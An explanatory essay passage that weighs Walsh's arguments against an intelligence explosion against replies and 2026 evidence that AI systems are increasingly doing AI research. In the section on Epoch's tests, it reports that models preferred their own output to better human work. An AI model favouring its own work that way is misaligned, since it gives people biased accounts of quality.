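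Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. The bend also depends on which measure is used. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of capability show no matching break in the trend. METR's researchers suggest that models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Loss can't capture that difference because it leaves out the later training that teaches models to solve problems, an omission Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

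### What went into the faster progress

Both measurements track progress per year, but Walsh's claim is about progress per unit of effort over many rounds. If effort rose enough, progress per year could double even while every discovery became harder. OpenAI's chart can't separate progress per year from progress per unit of effort, and Raschka says he would still like to see the same results plotted against training compute instead of dates.

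Research effort at Anthropic seems to have risen a great deal. METR is confident that the company's training compute did not start growing faster. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses this to estimate the increase. A model's capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute grew no faster than before, algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments and labour matter equally, and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. The easier discoveries also run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that Anthropic now needs about ten times as much research labour as it would have without AI.

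On these figures, a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the pace of progress. Cotra assumes diminishing returns to get the tenfold figure, so a sceptic can't cite it as evidence for them. The only independent check on it is informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put the speed-up from AI at about twelvefold.

More computing power for experiments could also explain part of the change. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers much more productive, Anthropic had good reason to give them more computing power. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and estimates that AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration. He is inferring what the company would sensibly do, and has no record of what it did.

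The same formula shows why limited computing power is a serious objection to an explosion driven by software alone. AI can supply more researchers, but it can't supply more chips by working harder. If AI labour doubles and the number of chips stays the same, research effort rises only about 1.46 times. An r measured for labour and computing power together would then have to exceed about 1.8, rather than 1, for progress to keep accelerating. The formula may also understate the problem, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. If some experiments have to run at full scale, more researchers will hardly help beyond some point.

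In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three links and asks what METR's results imply for each. More capable models yield more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces more capable models. He now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of ordinary progress seems to have produced a very large increase in labour. He changed his mind only slightly about the link from labour to effort. The results count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power, but they don't test the more moderate view that computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. He also thinks effort produces somewhat more capability than he had assumed. He concludes that an explosion has become more likely but that it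 "could still go either way".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks. This is evidence that diminishing returns were not already preventing acceleration in 2026. But it covers about a year, in which people still directed the most important research, and gains can stay strong for much longer than that before levelling off.

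Cotra's reasoning shows how the acceleration could end. The easier discoveries run out sooner and the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the new pace. If it stopped rising while the supply of computing power grew as before, progress would slow again, even with every AI researcher still at work.

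## Walsh's five other arguments and the replies to them

Walsh gives five other reasons why an intelligence explosion might not happen, even if AI research kept yielding strong returns. Some raise doubts about whether machines could start the process at all, and others describe what might stop it later.

### The fast-thinking dog

Believers in a singularity often point out that chips are much faster than neurons. Walsh replies that a dog would still be unlikely to play chess if it thought faster, an idea he adapts from Vinge. Human intelligence also takes years of experience and training, which he doubts a higher clock speed can replace.

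Yampolskiy replies that nobody has done the experiment. He suggests that a dog might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training, since its brain is a neural network much like ours. He compares the dog's brain to the Intel 286, a 1980s processor that was too slow to recognise live speech but could if it ran faster. But a faster 286 would succeed only because somebody had written a speech-recognition program for it, and Walsh doubts whether a dog's brain contains anything like a program for chess. Yampolskiy was closer to Walsh in a 2015 paper, where he wrote that a system that only gets more hardware is not improving itself recursively, because it becomes no better at making improvements.

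The dog is also the wrong comparison, because an explosion would involve speeding up systems that can already do research. Chalmers imagined a being that does the Manhattan Project's five years of work in a second. It runs about 160 million times as fast as the original scientists but needs only ideas that they could have had.

Large numbers of researchers could have a similar effect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million expert researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI as good as those researchers cost no more to run than today's systems. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) that OpenAI can generate a day by the roughly 500,000 that an AI uses on research that would take a person a working day.

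Walsh's point about experience still has some force, because a researcher who thinks a million times faster has to wait just as long for a slow experiment to finish. Chan and colleagues say the most significant delay of this kind is training runs, which can take three months or more. They also say there is no direct evidence of how much these runs would slow progress.

### Human intelligence as a tipping point

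In many accounts of the singularity, machine intelligence takes off soon after it passes the human level. Walsh calls this anthropocentric. Copernicus and Darwin taught us that we are less special than we like to believe. Human intelligence also spans a wide range, so it is unclear which human a machine would have to beat. Walsh allows that some level of intelligence might be a tipping point, but he says that anyone who takes for granted that people can build a machine above that level is assuming the conclusion.

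Yampolskiy answers that the human level is special because of the Church-Turing thesis. The thesis is that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can compute anything a person could compute by following rules with unlimited time and paper. He infers that human intelligence is equivalent to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

This doesn't help him much. Ordinary computers have been universal for decades, apart from their limited memory, and no explosion has followed. The thesis also leaves out how long a computation takes. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, grants that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might eventually understand human civilisation, but no such ant will ever exist. Chalmers, replying to another critic, the logician Selmer Bringsjord, similarly points out that mice, apes, ordinary people and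 Einstein all belong to the same computational class. We can't tell from membership of that class when a machine will be able to design a better one.

A more useful reply is that the relevant ability is AI research. People do that research now, so machines can take it over once they are about as good at it. Nothing else about the human level has to be special, and the machines could still be worse than us at many other things. Chan and colleagues think that the productivity gains from automating research have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

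In his 2018 book, Walsh argues that a tipping point is unlikely to lie below the human level. If it did, people could probably have simulated a machine at that level and used it to build a smarter one, which would have started the process already. He concludes that the tipping point must be at the human level or above, and perhaps so far above that we are not smart enough to build a machine that reaches it.

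This argument treats the tipping point as a matter of intelligence alone. But anyone with enough chips can copy a program, which is impossible with a good researcher. 20 million machines working day and night might change a great deal, even if each were slightly worse than a good researcher and would change little by itself. That human researchers have not set off an explosion by themselves is therefore weak evidence about what machines of the same ability would do.

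### Doing a task and improving at it

Walsh considers his "meta-intelligence" argument one of the strongest, and Yampolskiy says it is probably the strongest of the six. Walsh accuses believers in a singularity of confusing the intelligence to do a task with the ability to get better at doing it. His example in the 2018 book is Deep Speech 2, a system from the Chinese company Baidu that learned to transcribe Mandarin better than people do. Learning Mandarin again would take it just as long, and its skill did not improve the deep-learning algorithm behind it. Similarly, people still learn a second language as slowly as ever, despite all that researchers have found out about the brain.

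Walsh attacks Chalmers's claim that, soon after building an AI by machine learning, "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm". Chalmers's "we" refers to people, so whether Deep Speech 2 can improve itself doesn't matter to this step. Walsh's objection applies to the later steps, in which the machines do the designing.

Yampolskiy replies that a machine superior to people in every domain would also be superior at AI research. That is true by definition, but it assumes a superintelligent machine and doesn't explain how we would get one. A better reply is that AI research is itself a task, and getting better at it helps a machine improve its own learning algorithm, whereas getting better at Mandarin does not. If machines can do AI research, Walsh's distinction therefore fails for the one task on which Good's argument depends.

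Walsh was right in 2016 to say that deep-learning algorithms had not improved themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That figure doesn't show who had the ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a more informative one, the share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

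Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People choose the goal and the measure of success, but within those limits the model is improving how machines learn.

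Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI more of the research to do. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as deceiving users or agreeing with their mistakes. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small model with it, and posted the score so the others could build on it. For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents never saw.

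Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

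In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best brought the model's score on an automated audit of its behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is close to what Walsh said had never happened, but Sonnet 5 was making its successor better behaved, and the experiment did not test whether it could make a successor more intelligent. Sonnet 5 could also only write training data and could not invent a new training method.

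AI does worse when nobody has set a clear target. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. In the previous round, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in a few weeks.

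Epoch studies AI but does not build it, so its tasks are only indirect evidence about research inside an AI company. But Anthropic also reports large gaps in its models' judgement about which goals to pursue. It tried to measure a narrower kind of judgement, the choice of what to do next, using 129 moments at which one of its researchers had chosen badly. Shown only the work up to that point, its best model suggested a better next step than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. These figures suggest that the models' judgement is improving, but they don't show that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had made poor choices.

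Walsh's claim that improvements to learning algorithms come only from people is therefore no longer true. His distinction still holds for most tasks, and people still choose most of the problems that AI researchers work on. Whether that is enough to prevent an explosion depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that new ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says that years of attempts to have models improve new AI systems brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. He and Anthropic could both be right if most progress consists of minor improvements.

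More data may not settle this. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus on whether progress will accelerate or level off as AI does more of the research. People with different assumptions about how AI research works can read the same figures differently. However, METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that the part of the research AI can already do matters a good deal.

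### Limits of intelligence

Walsh points out that any thinking machine has to obey the laws of physics. It can't send signals faster than light, for example, or predict exactly when a radioactive atom will decay. He thinks intelligence might also have limits that emerge from its own complexity. His example is Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. The estimate comes from a correlation between brain size and group size in primates.

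Dunbar's number is an odd example of a fixed limit, because the correlation behind it implies that a primate with a larger brain could manage a larger group. A clearer example, from Yampolskiy's earlier work, is draughts (checkers). Researchers worked out perfect play in 2007, and extra intelligence cannot improve on it.

The usual reply is that the limits on intelligence in general may lie far above the human level. Yampolskiy says they could be so distant that they would not affect what we saw during an explosion. Chalmers would be extremely surprised if evolution had come close to the limits of what computation can do. Walsh partly agrees, since he expects the physical limits on electronic or quantum machines to be much higher than those on brains. He sees no reason to suppose that people are near the limits of intelligence, but equally little reason to think that those limits must be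 far beyond us.

This leaves him with a weaker objection than he needs. A limit would rule out a singularity as he defines it if it were at twice the human level, but not if it were at ten thousand times. Even Chan and colleagues accept that r, the returns to research, must eventually fall below 1 as AI runs into computational and physical limits, but they say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

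Gwern warns that even if the limit on intelligence is not far above the human level, reaching it could make a large difference. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever, and people have about 113 times as many as a cat. Extra neurons seem to have brought diminishing returns throughout, but the increase from cats to people still gave humans control of the planet.

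### Computational complexity

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even exponential progress barely helps. Suppose a planner has to check every order in which to do n jobs. There are n! orders, so going from 20 jobs to 21 takes 21 times as much computing. If computing power doubles every year, that one extra job takes 4.4 years of progress, and going from 100 jobs to 101 takes 6.7 years. Other problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case. For instance, no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running.

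Yampolskiy replies that a machine could be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems, since nobody else can solve them either. His claim that quantum computers would avoid most such limits is less convincing, because they can't solve undecidable problems and nobody knows how to make them solve the hardest planning problems quickly.

Gwern's essay answers a similar argument by the writer Ramez Naam. Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is 70% of its own. Gwern points out that the AI could copy itself and get a mind with 100% of its intelligence. On a more sensible reading of Naam, the same amount of computing yields a smaller gain each time, and an AI could respond by using more computing. That would be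 difficult in an explosion driven by software alone, where the supply of chips stays fixed.

Gwern's main objection is that the theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but practical problems seldom require those. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a hard problem, but researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. For 1.9 million cities, they have found a route within 0.05% of the shortest. Go is also very hard in theory, but programs beat every human player. A small advantage can also be enough to win reliably. By Gwern's calculation, a chess program expected to win 94% of its games against the world's best player would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

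These examples show that complexity won't stop machines from surpassing people, but Walsh never claimed it would. He accepts that AI often gets by with good approximations, and says only that there are limits to how good they can be. He doesn't show, however, that making an AI more intelligent requires solving the problems for which even approximations fail.

Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in neural networks, provides evidence for both sides. The standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, and decades of human work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes what came next. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, and outside researchers have since proved that result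 independently. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent can go no lower, and formalised the value in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI made an improvement that people had failed to find for decades, and then showed that no later system, however intelligent, will improve the exponent again.

Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, lowering it from 2.37 to 2.25 would cut the number of steps to about a third, and reaching 2 would have cut it by another factor of ten. These figures leave out constant factors, which Gwern rightly says can matter more than the exponent in practice. The proof doesn't limit other ways of making AI more efficient, such as designing networks that need fewer multiplications.

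### Which arguments support a plateau

Walsh's points about limits and complexity give reasons why returns would diminish, which his record of past AI systems does not. If intelligence has an upper limit and each generation closes half the remaining distance to it, each gain is half the last, as in Walsh's own example. Complexity can create such a limit where a best possible method exists, as it does for the exponent of matrix multiplication. In the planning example there is no limit, but progress keeps slowing, as in Yampolskiy's harmonic series.

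The arguments about speed, the human level and meta-intelligence are independent of diminishing returns. If machines could never work on their own design, for instance, there would be no explosion even if every improvement were as easy to find as the last. Walsh's diminishing-returns argument could also hold even if these three fail. For example, AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, but their discoveries may still get harder to make.
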